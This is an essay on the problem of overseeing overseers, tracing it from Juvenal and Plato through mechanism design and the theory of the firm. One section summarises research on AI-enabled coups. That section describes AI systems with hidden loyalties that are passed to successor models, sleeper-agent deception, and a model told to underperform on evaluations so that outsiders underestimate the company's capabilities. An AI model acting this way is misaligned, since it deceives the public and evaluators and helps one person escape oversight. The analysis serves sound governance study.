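# Who guards the guardians: the regress of oversight, from constitutions and armies to AI laboratories

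## What the regress of oversight is and why it arises

The regress of oversight is the problem that every overseer needs an overseer. It arises whenever people try to control someone powerful by placing someone more powerful above them. Suppose the members of an organisation fear what their chief might do, so they appoint a custodian who can inspect the chief's work, countermand the chief's orders and dismiss the chief. The custodian now holds the power the members feared, since anyone who can dismiss a chief can also install an obedient one. A second custodian above the first would hold the same power, and so would a third. However long the chain is, it ends in an apex, a person or body whom nobody in the chain can overrule. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

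The problem is how to control a feared insider, someone who could misuse power without having to break in. The chief in this story holds office legitimately and already has the keys, unlike a burglar, whom a lock keeps out, or a spy, whom a background check may turn away. The custodian is a hierarchical fix, an attempt to control the insider through a higher authority.

### Juvenal and Plato

The usual motto for the problem, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards themselves?"), began as a joke about adultery. In Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a Roman poem of the early second century against women and marriage, the speaker's friends advise him to lock up his wife. He asks who will guard the guards, and adds that a clever wife "begins with them". In a longer version of the passage, found at Oxford in 1899, the guards keep her secrets in return for sex, and "participation seals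 their lips". Scholars still dispute whether Juvenal wrote that version.

A custodian can fail in two ways. It can abuse its new power, or it can collude with those it watches, which means agreeing with them, openly or tacitly, at the expense of the people both should serve. Juvenal's guards fail in the second way, by joining the person they were hired to watch. Adding another layer of oversight does not automatically prevent either failure.

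In Plato's *Republic*, written some five centuries earlier, Glaucon says that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard, but he is only agreeing with Socrates that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk and not know where he is. A few pages later Socrates is much less trusting. He compares bad guardians to sheepdogs that turn on the flock like wolves, and when Glaucon assures him that the guardians' education has surely been good, he declines to affirm it. He proposes precautions that rely on character but also remove temptation and allow inspection. The city is to test future rulers from childhood with toil, fear and pleasure, and to teach them a "noble lie" that the land is their mother and the citizens their brothers. They may own nothing beyond necessities, may not touch gold or silver, receive a fixed stipend with no surplus, and may have no house or storeroom that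 others cannot enter at will.

### Why the head of an AI laboratory may be the person to fear

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and called this awkward for someone in his job to say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that he was uneasy about how much power a few company leaders had acquired "almost overnight, almost by accident".

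The fullest account of how such a leader could misuse that power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate. Any of them can refuse, and that possibility has limited rulers throughout history. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military coup in Ghana, after which discontent spread so widely that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. Sufficiently capable AI could remove this limit by letting a leader replace the people who might refuse.

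The simplest route is an AI workforce loyal only to the leader, which can come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a laboratory trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity, and wins. The system therefore follows instructions that are unethical but legal, including an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems.

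The second danger is hidden loyalties. A system with one would appear to serve its users and the law while working for a single person. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until descendants of the original system control military equipment. Even careful testing by an army when it buys the equipment would then come too late. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, though Forethought's researchers say such deception was still basic and easy to find in 2025. They worry that later auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to the model's internals and training data.

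Laboratory leaders can also have exclusive access to powerful models. Laboratories use new models internally for months before releasing them, and the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons design, may never reach the public. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of these abilities, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would find that hard to prevent. The executive could also tell a loyal model to do badly on evaluations so that outsiders underestimate what the company has. A leader would not need control of everything to seize power, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

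The report says that each of the three dangers depends on abilities far beyond those of AI systems in April 2025, and it argues from invented scenarios because there has been no such coup to study. Davidson raised several objections himself on AXRP. Someone might keep a copy of a compromised model and expose it years later with a better test. An army would also run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, and one company might fail to control them all. The host, Daniel Filan, added that an executive who manages to hide a loyalty in a model should worry that the model is hiding goals of its own. Davidson was mostly unpersuaded, because the company could run private tests that it had never trained the model to pass, but he agreed that this worry would make an executive slower to push the system into the army. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about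 10% but called the number "very made up", so it deserves less weight than the mechanism.

The regress begins with the choice of overseer. The state is the obvious candidate to oversee a laboratory, but Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside laboratory leaders as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In two of its scenarios, a government first brings all advanced AI development under one authority for the sake of national security. In the first, the project's appointed director replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him, has them build hidden loyalties into the army's machines, and surrounds the White House with robots when he disagrees with the President. In the second, the President and a few officials keep the best hacking tools for themselves, and the President uses them to seize the army's machines and dissolve the legislature.

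Davidson thinks companies and presidents face different obstacles as insiders. A company has exclusive access to its own models by default but must keep any disloyalty secret. A president has to intervene heavily to get exclusive access, but can then act openly by claiming a legitimate reason for each step. Having a president oversee a company therefore replaces one set of obstacles with another.

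### A chain of command against joint consent

A simple calculation shows what adding another layer of hierarchy can and cannot do. It assumes, purely for illustration, that every officeholder has a 5% chance of trying to use the office to seize power.

In a chain of oversight where the person at the top can see and overrule everything below, the risk depends only on that person. A good overseer can stop a bad chief, but the chief cannot stop a bad overseer. If each person has an independent 5% chance of turning bad, the risk is 5% whether the chain has one layer or five. Adding an overseer therefore helps only to the extent that the new overseer is more trustworthy than whoever was previously at the top. It can also increase the risk. If the overseer gains the chief's powers but cannot see what the chief is doing, either can act alone, and the chance that at least one of them turns bad is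 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

Now suppose the dangerous act needs the consent of three people, none of whom can overrule the others. This is a mutual check, in which two or more bodies can block or remove one another and none is supreme. If the three turn bad independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125% (one in 8,000).

That result depends mostly on independence. One bribe, ideology, party or war scare could sway all three people at once. If 2 of each person's 5 percentage points of risk come from a shared cause like this, the overall risk can never fall below 2%, however many people must agree. Requiring consent also blocks some good acts, because honest people make mistakes. If each person wrongly blocks 10% of good acts, independently of the others, three people together block 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

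| People who must consent | Risk if they turn independently | Risk with a 2% shared cause | Good acts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 41% |

When the same cause could corrupt everyone who must approve an act, nearly all the benefit of adding people comes from the second person. Any others add delay and very little safety, unless they differ from the first two in whatever might corrupt them. Blocking a quarter of good acts may be reasonable for handing over control of an army but absurd for approving a budget.

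The calculation also assumes that nobody can perform the act without the required consents. If one holder can do it alone, a veto on paper leaves the risk at 5%. This is why the loyal AI workforce matters so much to the argument. A coup has always needed the consent of soldiers and officials, whether or not a constitution gave them a vote. A leader who can replace them with AI moves from the lower rows of the table to the top one, and going from three consents to one multiplies the risk by 400.

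### Ways to end the chain

People have tried to end the regress in roughly four ways, and most working institutions mix them.

One way to end the regress is to rely on a final overseer trusted for their character. Plato's tests for guardians serve this purpose, as does the care some countries take in choosing judges. This works as long as the right people are chosen, holding office doesn't corrupt them, and their successors are just as trustworthy.

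Another approach is to pay the final overseer to watch carefully instead of relying on their character. The standard example is the owner of a firm, called the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else and so loses money by watching carelessly. This incentive covers only what affects the owner's income, so it doesn't protect outsiders when harming them is profitable.

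The chain can also form a circle, in which each guard watches another and none is at the top. The calculation above shows the appeal of this arrangement and its weak points, which are a shared cause, deadlock, and the possibility that one member can act without the rest.

Finally, enforcement can rest with large groups, such as voters who remove an official, neighbours who watch one another's use of water, or soldiers who refuse to march. Such groups are hard to bribe, but they also find it hard to act together. On AXRP, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, a book on military coups by Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters win by convincing each soldier that the others have already accepted the new regime. They capture the radio station and announce a victory, and soldiers take the lack of objection as confirmation. A tenth of an army can prevail in this way over a majority that would have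 preferred the old government, because no soldier wants to risk resisting alone.

All four still require somebody to judge character, set the pay, choose the members of the circle or count the votes. Reich (2016), in *Incomplete Designs*, treats this as a general weakness of legal reform. Reformers notice that an institution decides badly and write new rules for it, but the rules need further decisions before they work, and imperfect institutions make those too. One of his examples is the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which gives procedural rights to foreigners under arrest because governments tend to neglect outsiders. In the United States, much of the responsibility for implementing it fell to state and local governments, which saw little benefit in protecting foreigners and repeatedly failed to do so. Reich borrows the name "inside/outside fallacy" for the mistake of recognizing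 an institution's limits when diagnosing a problem but overlooking them when proposing a solution.

In the worst case, a design defeats itself because it needs what it is meant to provide. A new legislature needs fair rules of debate but has none under which to adopt them. A constitutional convention should represent the people, but it meets because the country lacks a good way of choosing representatives. Reich still thinks reform is possible, since legislatures do adopt workable rules and conventions succeed "all the time". He distinguishes "leverage designs", which need less of some quality than they produce, from "echo designs", which need more of it than they will ever supply. A constitutional convention is an echo design, and he suggests that it may need unusually good people, or procedures such as unanimity and long debate that would be too slow for ordinary business.

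On that distinction, an apex trusted for its character looks like an echo, since whoever selects it needs at least as much integrity. Joint consent looks more like leverage, because three people who are each only 95% reliable can together be far safer than any one of them. But someone still has to pick the three, and if the chief picks them all, the act may in effect need only the chief's consent.

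## Hurwicz's model of enforcers who have interests of their own

A designer of oversight has to choose whose consent an act requires and give those people reasons to refuse when they should. Economists study design problems like this in implementation theory, which starts from the outcome a designer wants and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Hurwicz, who helped found the field, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that theorists usually take for granted that someone will make everyone else follow the rules.

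### Rules for self-interested players

An auction shows the parts of the theory. Suppose a seller wants a painting to go to whoever values it most, but only the buyers know what it is worth to them. Maria would pay up to 100 and Tom up to 70. The seller asks each for a sealed bid and announces that the higher bidder will get the painting and pay the amount of the lower bid.

Maria and Tom are the players, and the bids they can make are their strategies. An outcome function assigns a result, here an owner and a price, to each combination of strategies. The strategies and the outcome function together form a mechanism, which is a set of rules. The mechanism becomes a game once the players have preferences, because each outcome then gives each player a payoff, a number for how much they like it. Hurwicz illustrates the difference between outcomes and payoffs with the American presidential election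 of 2000, in which the outcome was George W. Bush and the payoffs were how people felt about that. A legislature can directly change a mechanism but not people's preferences.

Economists predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Honest bidding is an equilibrium here. If both bid honestly, Maria wins and pays 70. She could not lower her price by bidding less, because she pays what Tom bid, and she might lose the painting. Tom would have to bid over 100 to win, and would then pay 100 for something worth 70 to him. The seller gets the intended outcome without knowing anyone's values or relying on anyone's honesty.

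Public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, seemed to pose a harder problem. In the 1950s Paul Samuelson argued that people who had to pay according to their benefit would understate it, and he conjectured that every decentralised scheme would have the same problem. In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard found rules under which three or more self-interested people would reach an efficient result. Hurwicz welcomed such findings but thought they left open whether anyone could enforce the rules.

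### The game people can actually play

An auctioneer who opens the sealed bids and earns a commission on the price has a reason to cheat. He can read Maria's bid of 100, slip in a false bid of 99 and charge her 99. The announced rules don't include this move, so the proof that honest bidding is an equilibrium doesn't cover it. Once Maria suspects the trick, she has a reason to bid less than 100. If she bids below 70, the painting goes to the buyer who values it less, even though neither buyer has broken a rule.

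Hurwicz separates the legal game, which the designer wants people to play, from the true game, which contains every move they could make, legal or not, with its real consequences. He rejects the claim, made by some economists, that Nash equilibria enforce themselves because nobody gains by leaving one. The usual argument for this claim compares a player's legal strategy only with other legal strategies, but a player may gain a lot by switching to an illegal one.

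For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when the true game makes illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. A strict version would require every illegal strategy to be worse than some legal one, whatever other people do. Hurwicz thinks this is too demanding, since even a normally law-abiding person may lose by staying honest when others cheat.

Hurwicz uses "implementation" to mean more than punishment. A law on public pensions, for example, needs officials to check claims, collect the money and pay it out. These officials are also players in the true game, and the law succeeds when that game's equilibrium gives the results the legislature intended. Whether a law can work therefore depends partly on what people want. Hurwicz suggests Prohibition, which American governments never managed to enforce effectively, as an example of a law that could not work.

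### Where Hurwicz thinks the chain can stop

Treating guardians as players brings back the regress, because each guardian then needs a reason to behave. Hurwicz answers, from what he calls "casual empiricism", that many rules hold reasonably well in practice, so the chain of guardians must sometimes stop. He offers several ways it could.

A few rules need no human guardian once the punishment is in place. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and some tribes in what is now Washington state used to leave offenders on an island without a boat, too far out to swim back. But a person still has to install the device or take the offender to the island.

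Hurwicz gives more weight to "intervenors", his term for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or standing to discipline the guardians below them. He thinks such people are rare but do exist, and he has certain judges in mind. In the model, an intervenor is a player who prefers not to make illegal moves and whose strategies include ways of influencing others. The payoff function thus represents the character for which the guardian at the top is trusted.

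Hurwicz also thinks self-interest can be enough to keep enforcers honest. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters can remove them, and successors who saw this happen have a selfish reason to stay honest. Oversight then runs in a circle, since the supervisors guard the police, the police guard the citizens, and the citizens guard the supervisors by voting.

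Ambition can have the same effect without an election. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected higher judicial officials then organised a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt members. The sting helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

Hurwicz's simplest design has three guards. The first watches a treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Hurwicz says that this circle succeeds if being watched makes each guard behave truthfully. That condition assumes away most of the difficulty, since the three could agree to split the treasure. His lecture shows that the regress can end, but not how often it does.

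### Why people keep to one set of rules

In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, Roger Myerson (2009), who shared the prize with Hurwicz, uses chess to examine what holds the legal game in place. Either player could reach across the board and grab the other's king, but doing so would damage their reputation in the larger "game of life". Chess is a legal game inside this true game, but it is not an equilibrium of the true game, because an equilibrium would specify every move and the rules of chess let players choose among legal ones.

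Myerson therefore describes enforceable rules with a looser idea, the curb set (short for "closed under rational behaviour"). A curb set gives each player a range of permitted moves, and anyone who expects the others to stay within their ranges does best by staying within their own. Obeying the law then has to be in a player's interest only when they expect others to obey, rather than even when others cheat.

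One true game can contain many curb sets, so the physical facts do not determine which rules a country has. Myerson asks what would stop someone from writing a rival American constitution on "a bigger piece of parchment" and acting on it. Everyone else would treat this as treason, because they expect one another to follow the existing document. The rules also describe the behaviour of the officials who are supposed to punish anyone who breaks them.

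Such expectations often settle on a focal point, Thomas Schelling's name for an option that people choose because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it too. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows how focal points can give someone power without any force behind it. Two peasants meet at a ripe field. If only one claims the crop, that peasant gets it, but if both claim it, they fight. Suppose the crop is worth 3 and each loses 1 in a fight. When nothing distinguishes the two, the equilibrium is for each to claim with a probability of 3/4. They fight 56% of the time, and on average neither gains anything. If a recognised leader names one of them as the owner, each does best by following the ruling, because each expects the other to follow it. The leader can settle the dispute without police as long as the peasants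 share the belief that the leader's rulings are obeyed.

### Paying officials and judging the paymaster

Officials who punish offenders also have chances to abuse their power. Myerson uses an older model by Gary Becker and George Stigler, in which an official stays honest only if dishonesty puts at risk future pay worth at least the gain from abuse divided by the chance of discovery. An official who could steal 1 million with a one-in-twenty chance of discovery must have at least 20 million in future pay to lose. High office therefore has to pay very well when temptation is great and discovery is unlikely.

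To recover the cost, a ruler could charge candidates a fee for the job and return it when they retire if they had behaved honestly. But the ruler would then profit from convicting honest officials and selling their posts again, so the scheme only moves the temptation from the officials to the ruler.

Myerson uses a model of a provincial governor to show how hard this temptation is to remove. The ruler cannot see whether the governor is corrupt, but can see crises such as riots, which happen more often under corrupt governors. Suppose that corruption would bring the governor 10 a year and cause an extra crisis every five years. Each crisis must then cost the governor 50 in promised future pay, so that the expected loss cancels the gain. Suppose also that the governor could get 100 by rebelling.

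If a crisis strikes when a governor has 170 in promised pay, that pay should drop to 120. But the next crisis would cut it to 70, and the governor would then prefer to rebel. The best plan is to call the governor to court for a trial with a random element. The governor has an 80% chance of returning to office with 150 in promised pay and a 20% chance of leaving with nothing, so the average is still 120.

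The ruler, however, would rather convict every time and resell the post. Someone therefore has to watch the trial, and Myerson gives this role to the other high officials, who have a reason to care because a ruler who cheats one governor may cheat them next. If they stop trusting the ruler's promises, they can rebel or turn corrupt.

Myerson reaches a similar conclusion about Hurwicz's circle of guards. To judge whether the third guard is watching the second properly, the first must know what the second has been doing, and the second's job includes watching the first. Each guard therefore needs to know about all the others. Myerson thinks the circle must become something like a court, a group small enough to meet, in which each member has a right to be heard by the rest.

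### A court that can depose its ruler

Myerson argues in the 2008 paper that an ambitious ruler needs such a court. In his model, whoever rules an island receives a steady income from it. Challengers appear at random, and to defeat them a ruler needs captains who will fight before they are paid. Once the battle is over, the ruler is tempted not to pay them.

An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so when a cheated captain leaves, the others do not find out. In what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains meet and talk, so if the ruler cheats one of them, all will desert at the next challenge. In a strong court, if the captains lose confidence in the ruler, a challenge follows at once and the ruler falls.

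Myerson works through a case with an income of 90 a year, a challenger every five years on average and a cost of 5 to each captain per battle. If rivals have 30 captains, a ruler who also has 30 wins half the battles and must promise each captain 2.5 a year, or 75 in all. Keeping the promise leaves the ruler with future income that has a present value of 100, while paying nobody and keeping the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. A ruler with a weak court would therefore cheat, and because the captains can foresee this, none of them will fight. With a strong court, cheating is worth nothing, so the captains can believe the promise.

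| Type of ruler | Rival force above which the ruler can recruit nobody |
|---|---|
| Absolute | about 12 captains |
| Weak court | about 16 captains |
| Strong court | about 38 captains |

In this example, rulers with strong courts settle at 30 captains each, and the other two types of ruler cannot compete at that level. The overseers are the ruler's subordinates, and he gives them the power to depose him because otherwise nobody would fight for him. Myerson calls the standards they hold him to his "personal constitution" and argues that written constitutions rest on it. A leader obeys the written constitution if breaking it would look to his supporters like cheating one of them.

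The protection covers only people the court regards as its own. A ruler can rob outsiders without alarming the courtiers, who may share the proceeds. Myerson also warns that a democracy is in danger when its most powerful officeholder can count on supporters' trust after openly violating the constitution.

Stalin and Ivan the Terrible are harder cases for the theory, because they terrorised their courtiers and spread enough suspicion to stop them from acting together. Myerson treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged their leader. That may explain how these rulers gained power, but it offers little help to anyone facing a ruler who already has it. The argument also depends on rulers needing captains who can refuse to fight. An AI workforce of the kind that Forethought's researchers describe would remove that need, so the ruler would no longer have that reason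 to tolerate a court.

### Making a monitor look

Courts and circles work only if their members check on one another, and checking takes effort. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposed a contract for a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make. The working-paper version, Rahman (2010), opens with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights and pay Bob only if his report matches what she did.

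The general version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report "he worked" without looking, and Friday, knowing this, would stop working, so perfect diligence is impossible. Their employer, the principal, instead secretly asks Friday to shirk now and then, and pays Robinson only for a correct report.

Suppose that looking reduces Robinson's payoff by 1 and that Friday has orders to shirk 10% of the time. Robinson receives *a* for correctly reporting work and *b* for correctly reporting shirking. If he looks, he expects 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* − 1. If he doesn't look and always reports work, he expects 0.9*a*. He will therefore look only if 0.1*b* is at least 1, so *b* must be at least 10. If he doesn't look and always reports shirking, he expects 0.1*b*, so 0.9*a* must also be at least 1, which means *a* must be at least 1.11. If Friday had orders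 to shirk less often, *b* would have to be larger.

| How often Friday has orders to shirk | Least reward for reporting shirking | Least reward for reporting work | Robinson's average pay if he looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.001 | 2 |

As tests become rarer, the average cost stays the same, so the principal can bring Friday as close as she likes to working all the time. But the single payment that she must be willing and able to make grows. If she can never pay more than 50, she has to test at least 2% of the time. Some work is also lost during tests, though Rahman notes that a harmless signal would do as well, such as asking Friday to change the colour of his socks.

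Similar schemes are common. American airport security has superimposed images of bombs on its X-ray inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in with all the cash.

Rahman assumes that the principal commits to the contract and that her secret instructions can be verified afterwards. Otherwise she could save 10 after each test by denying that it took place, and Robinson, expecting this, would stop looking. The contract's control over the monitor therefore depends on the principal above him.

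The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what his orders were, both can rest and Robinson can still give the right answer. Rahman has a version of the payments that gives Friday no reason to tell the truth about his orders, but he accepts that nothing in the two-man scheme stops Robinson from buying the information. Robinson would pay up to 1 for it, because that is the cost of looking. Ortner and Chassang (2017) find in *Making Corruption Harder* that a principal facing ordinary bribery can gain by randomising the monitor's incentives, so that the briber does not know what the monitor stands to lose.

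Adding a second worker, Saturday, helps with both weaknesses. The principal usually asks both men to work and sometimes secretly asks one of them to shirk. If Robinson's report matches the instructions, he pays whoever worked. If he is wrong about one man, he pays a penalty to the other, and if he is wrong about both, he pays each a very large penalty. All the money stays among the three men, so the principal gains nothing by lying about her instructions, and Rahman concludes that "nobody needs to monitor the principal". He also thinks a second worker makes it possible to design payments that resist collusion.

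The conclusion about the principal is a little too strong. She is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a small bribe from Robinson could be enough to make her lie. In a further version, the workers decide at random whether to work, and they report their own choices, so nobody has to issue secret instructions. That version still needs someone outside the group to supply or absorb money.

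### Specialists and the community

Rahman's monitor answers to a principal, whereas Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020) studies specialised enforcers who answer to the people they police. In the model, producers repeatedly choose how much to contribute to the common good. An enforcer can punish anyone who contributes too little, but punishing is a burden and brings the enforcer no direct benefit.

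The community could enforce cooperation without specialists by having everyone stop contributing as soon as anyone cheats. With an enforcer, the best arrangement is often for the enforcer to punish the cheat once, as harshly as the enforcer's own incentives allow, while everyone else immediately resumes cooperating. If the enforcer fails to punish, all cooperation stops. Enforcers would then lose a great deal, because they live on the benefits of cooperation or on taxes from it.

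Using both punishments against the cheat can backfire, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky show. Suppose that cooperation gives the enforcer 10 each year, and that the enforcer values each year at 90% of the one before. Future cooperation is then worth 90, so the enforcer will put up to 90 units of effort into punishment to preserve it. If the community also suspended cooperation for a year after every offence, future cooperation would be worth only 81 to the enforcer, who would punish less. The cheat would lose 9 from the suspension but face 9 fewer units of the enforcer's effort, so the total punishment would be weaker whenever a unit of effort does more than a unit of harm.

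Specialists do better than community enforcement when punishment is effective, people are patient and the group is large. When punishment is burdensome and weak, the best arrangement is for people to also withdraw some cooperation, and when it is very weak, the community does almost as well without specialists. Specialists also make mistakes less dangerous. Under community enforcement, one producer's mistake can start a general collapse, but with specialists the enforcer must make a mistake as well. If people independently make mistakes 1% of the time, this lowers the chance from 1% to 0.01%.

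The same reasoning applies to a hierarchy with any number of levels. Each level punishes failures in the one below, and the producers discipline the top level by threatening to stop cooperating. When one police officer neglects an offence, society therefore collapses only if every higher level fails too.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky mainly model enforcers who neglect their duty. They argue that the threat that deters neglect also deters enforcers from robbing the public, but only if robbery is as easy to observe as neglect. The threat therefore doesn't deter an insider who conceals the abuse from the community.

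### Which results do without a trusted apex

Hurwicz's intervenors are explicitly at the top of the chain of oversight. In Rahman's basic contract the principal is at the top, though this is less obvious. His two-worker version removes her financial motive to cheat but leaves her in charge of the secrets. Owners of firms could also hold the top position.

No one person is supreme in Myerson's strong court, because the ruler and the captains can each ruin the other. But together they are still above everyone outside the court, and they may agree on whom to exploit. The models with Hurwicz's voters and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's producers come closest to having no one above the rest, because the people at the bottom of the chain of oversight are also at its top.

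Even these arrangements depend on what people expect of one another, which the rules cannot guarantee. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model has another equilibrium, with the same people and the same powers, in which nobody cooperates and no enforcer punishes because nobody expects anyone else to. Likewise, if each of Myerson's captains expects the others to stay at home, they may all refuse to fight for a leader who would have paid them. Coup plotters exploit this dependence on expectations when they seize a radio station.

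## The owner as final monitor of the firm

Voters and producers can discipline the people above them only by acting together. Economists who study firms have a simpler answer to the regress, which needs only one selfish person at the top. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor. They proposed making the last monitor the residual claimant, who keeps the income left after everyone else is paid.

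### Why a team needs someone to watch it

Alchian and Demsetz begin with two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh the day's load, but the weight doesn't show how much each man contributed. They call this team production, meaning that people combine resources belonging to different owners and the result is not a sum of separate pieces of work. An employer therefore can't pay each man for his own output, as he could pay two tailors by the coat.

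If the two men split their earnings equally, one who eases off gets all the extra rest but bears only half of the lost income. Both men face this temptation, so both slack more than either would like. Replacing a slacker with a keen newcomer doesn't help much, since the newcomer faces the same temptation. The men do better if a third person specialises in watching how hard each one lifts, and adjusts their pay or dismisses them accordingly.

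This monitor could slack too. Suppose a larger crew earns 1,000 a week when everyone works and 900 when one member slacks, and wages come to 800. A monitor on a fixed salary loses nothing by missing the slacker. One who keeps the residual, the money left after wages, earns 200 when everyone works and 100 when one member slacks. Nobody has to watch her, because missing a single slacker halves her income.

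A claim to a firm's residual earnings is of little use to someone who can't act on what she sees. Alchian and Demsetz therefore define the owner by five rights: to keep the residual, to observe how people work, to be the one party common to all their contracts, to change the team's membership, and to sell all these rights. Being the common party lets her change one worker's terms without renegotiating everyone else's. The right to sell gives her a reason to care about what happens after she leaves, since a buyer will pay less for a firm she has run down.

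*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture on contracts, gives the mathematical version for a single worker. Suppose a manager rents a business for a fixed sum and keeps all its profits. She makes an effort that costs her 30 and yields 100 on average, because she keeps the whole 100, and she declines one that costs 30 and yields 20. She therefore makes exactly the efforts that are worth their cost, without supervision. But this result requires her to be indifferent to risk. A manager who fears a bad year would prefer a salary, which would again tempt her to slack.

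### The boat pullers and their whip

Economists like to illustrate the need for a monitor with a story about Chinese boat pullers. Cheung (1983), in *The Contractual Nature of the Firm*, describes a large group of workers who, before the Communists took power, towed a wooden boat from the shore and "actually agreed to the hiring of a monitor to whip them". Each puller would prefer to slack, but would accept the whip if it also made the others pull.

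The story that Chinese boatmen hired an overseer to whip them may not be true. The statistician Andrew Gelman looked into it in a blog post, *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?* (2022). The economist Steven Cheung wrote in 2018 that he was a seven-year-old wartime refugee, travelling by river through Guangxi, when his mother told him the boatmen had hired the overseer. He said she might have invented this to entertain him. Later writers moved the scene to the Yangtze, far from his route, and added a horrified American or English lady. In 2015 Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan quoted one of these versions in the *Journal of Political Economy* as Cheung's own words from 1983, but his 1983 article contains no such passage.

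Overseers with whips did exist. *Trackers*, a Royal Geographical Society fact sheet, reprints the traveller Isabella Bird's 1899 description of 300 men dragging a junk up a Yangtze rapid while gangers ran along the lines and brought down bamboo whips "with more sound than force". Her description doesn't show that the pullers had hired the gangers.

Even if true, the story fits Alchian and Demsetz's theory badly. A hired whipper earns a wage, so he has no more reason to be diligent than any other employee, and his employers are the people he whips. If they can dismiss him when the boat goes too slowly, he and the pullers monitor each other, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards. To be an owner in Alchian and Demsetz's sense, the whipper would have to pay the pullers fixed wages and keep the rest of the freight charge.

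### Ten partners who share equally

Holmström argues in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no way of sharing a team's earnings can replace a monitor if nobody can observe individual effort and the members divide everything they earn among themselves.

Suppose ten partners share a firm's earnings equally. Each can make an effort that costs him 30 and adds 100 to the firm's earnings. He receives only 10 of that 100, so he loses 20 by working. If all ten work, each receives 100 and gains 70 after the cost of his effort. But a partner who rests while the other nine work gains 90, so all ten rest and nobody earns anything.

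Unequal shares don't solve this. When earnings fall from 1,000 to 900, the partners know that someone has slacked but not who. To deter all ten, the rule has to cut each partner's pay by at least 30, or 300 in total. But the partners divide up all the earnings, so their total pay falls by only 100.

With three partners the sums would work in this example, because three cuts of 30 total only 90. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's article, gives the general proof, which shows that the sums fail even with two partners when they can vary their effort by small amounts. At the best level of effort, the burden on a partner of working one more minute equals what that minute earns the firm. To get both partners to work that last minute, the firm has to dock each of them the full value of a missing minute, and so take back twice what it has lost.

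Holmström's solution is to let pay fall by more than earnings do. The partners could agree that each gets 100 if the firm earns 1,000, and nothing if it earns less. Slacking then saves a partner 30 but costs him 100, so each partner works if he expects the others to. A partner who expects someone else to slack may as well slack too. But if the firm earns only 900, all ten partners would rather share it than throw it away, so they need an outsider with a right to take the money. Economists call this person a budget breaker, because the partners' pay no longer adds up to the firm's earnings. A firm might therefore need an owner who can collect when the team falls short, even if that owner never watches anyone.

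### The outsider who gains from failure

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, objected that the outsider who breaks the budget is tempted too. In the example, the outsider receives nothing when the partners succeed and 900 when one of them slacks. A partner who works ends the year 70 ahead, so the outsider can offer one partner slightly more than 70 to slack and keep almost 830. The other nine have then worked for nothing, and if they foresee the bribe, they won't work.

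A milder penalty shrinks the outsider's gain but also makes the partners cheaper to bribe.

| Each partner's loss if the firm misses its target | Smallest bribe that makes one partner slack | Outsider's gain after paying the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | just over 0 | almost 200 |
| 50 | just over 20 | almost 380 |
| 100 | just over 70 | almost 830 |

Any penalty below 30 does not deter slacking, so no penalty in this scheme solves the problem. Eswaran and Kotwal think this is why firms so often pay supervisors to watch workers instead of using a budget-breaking contract, which would save the expense.

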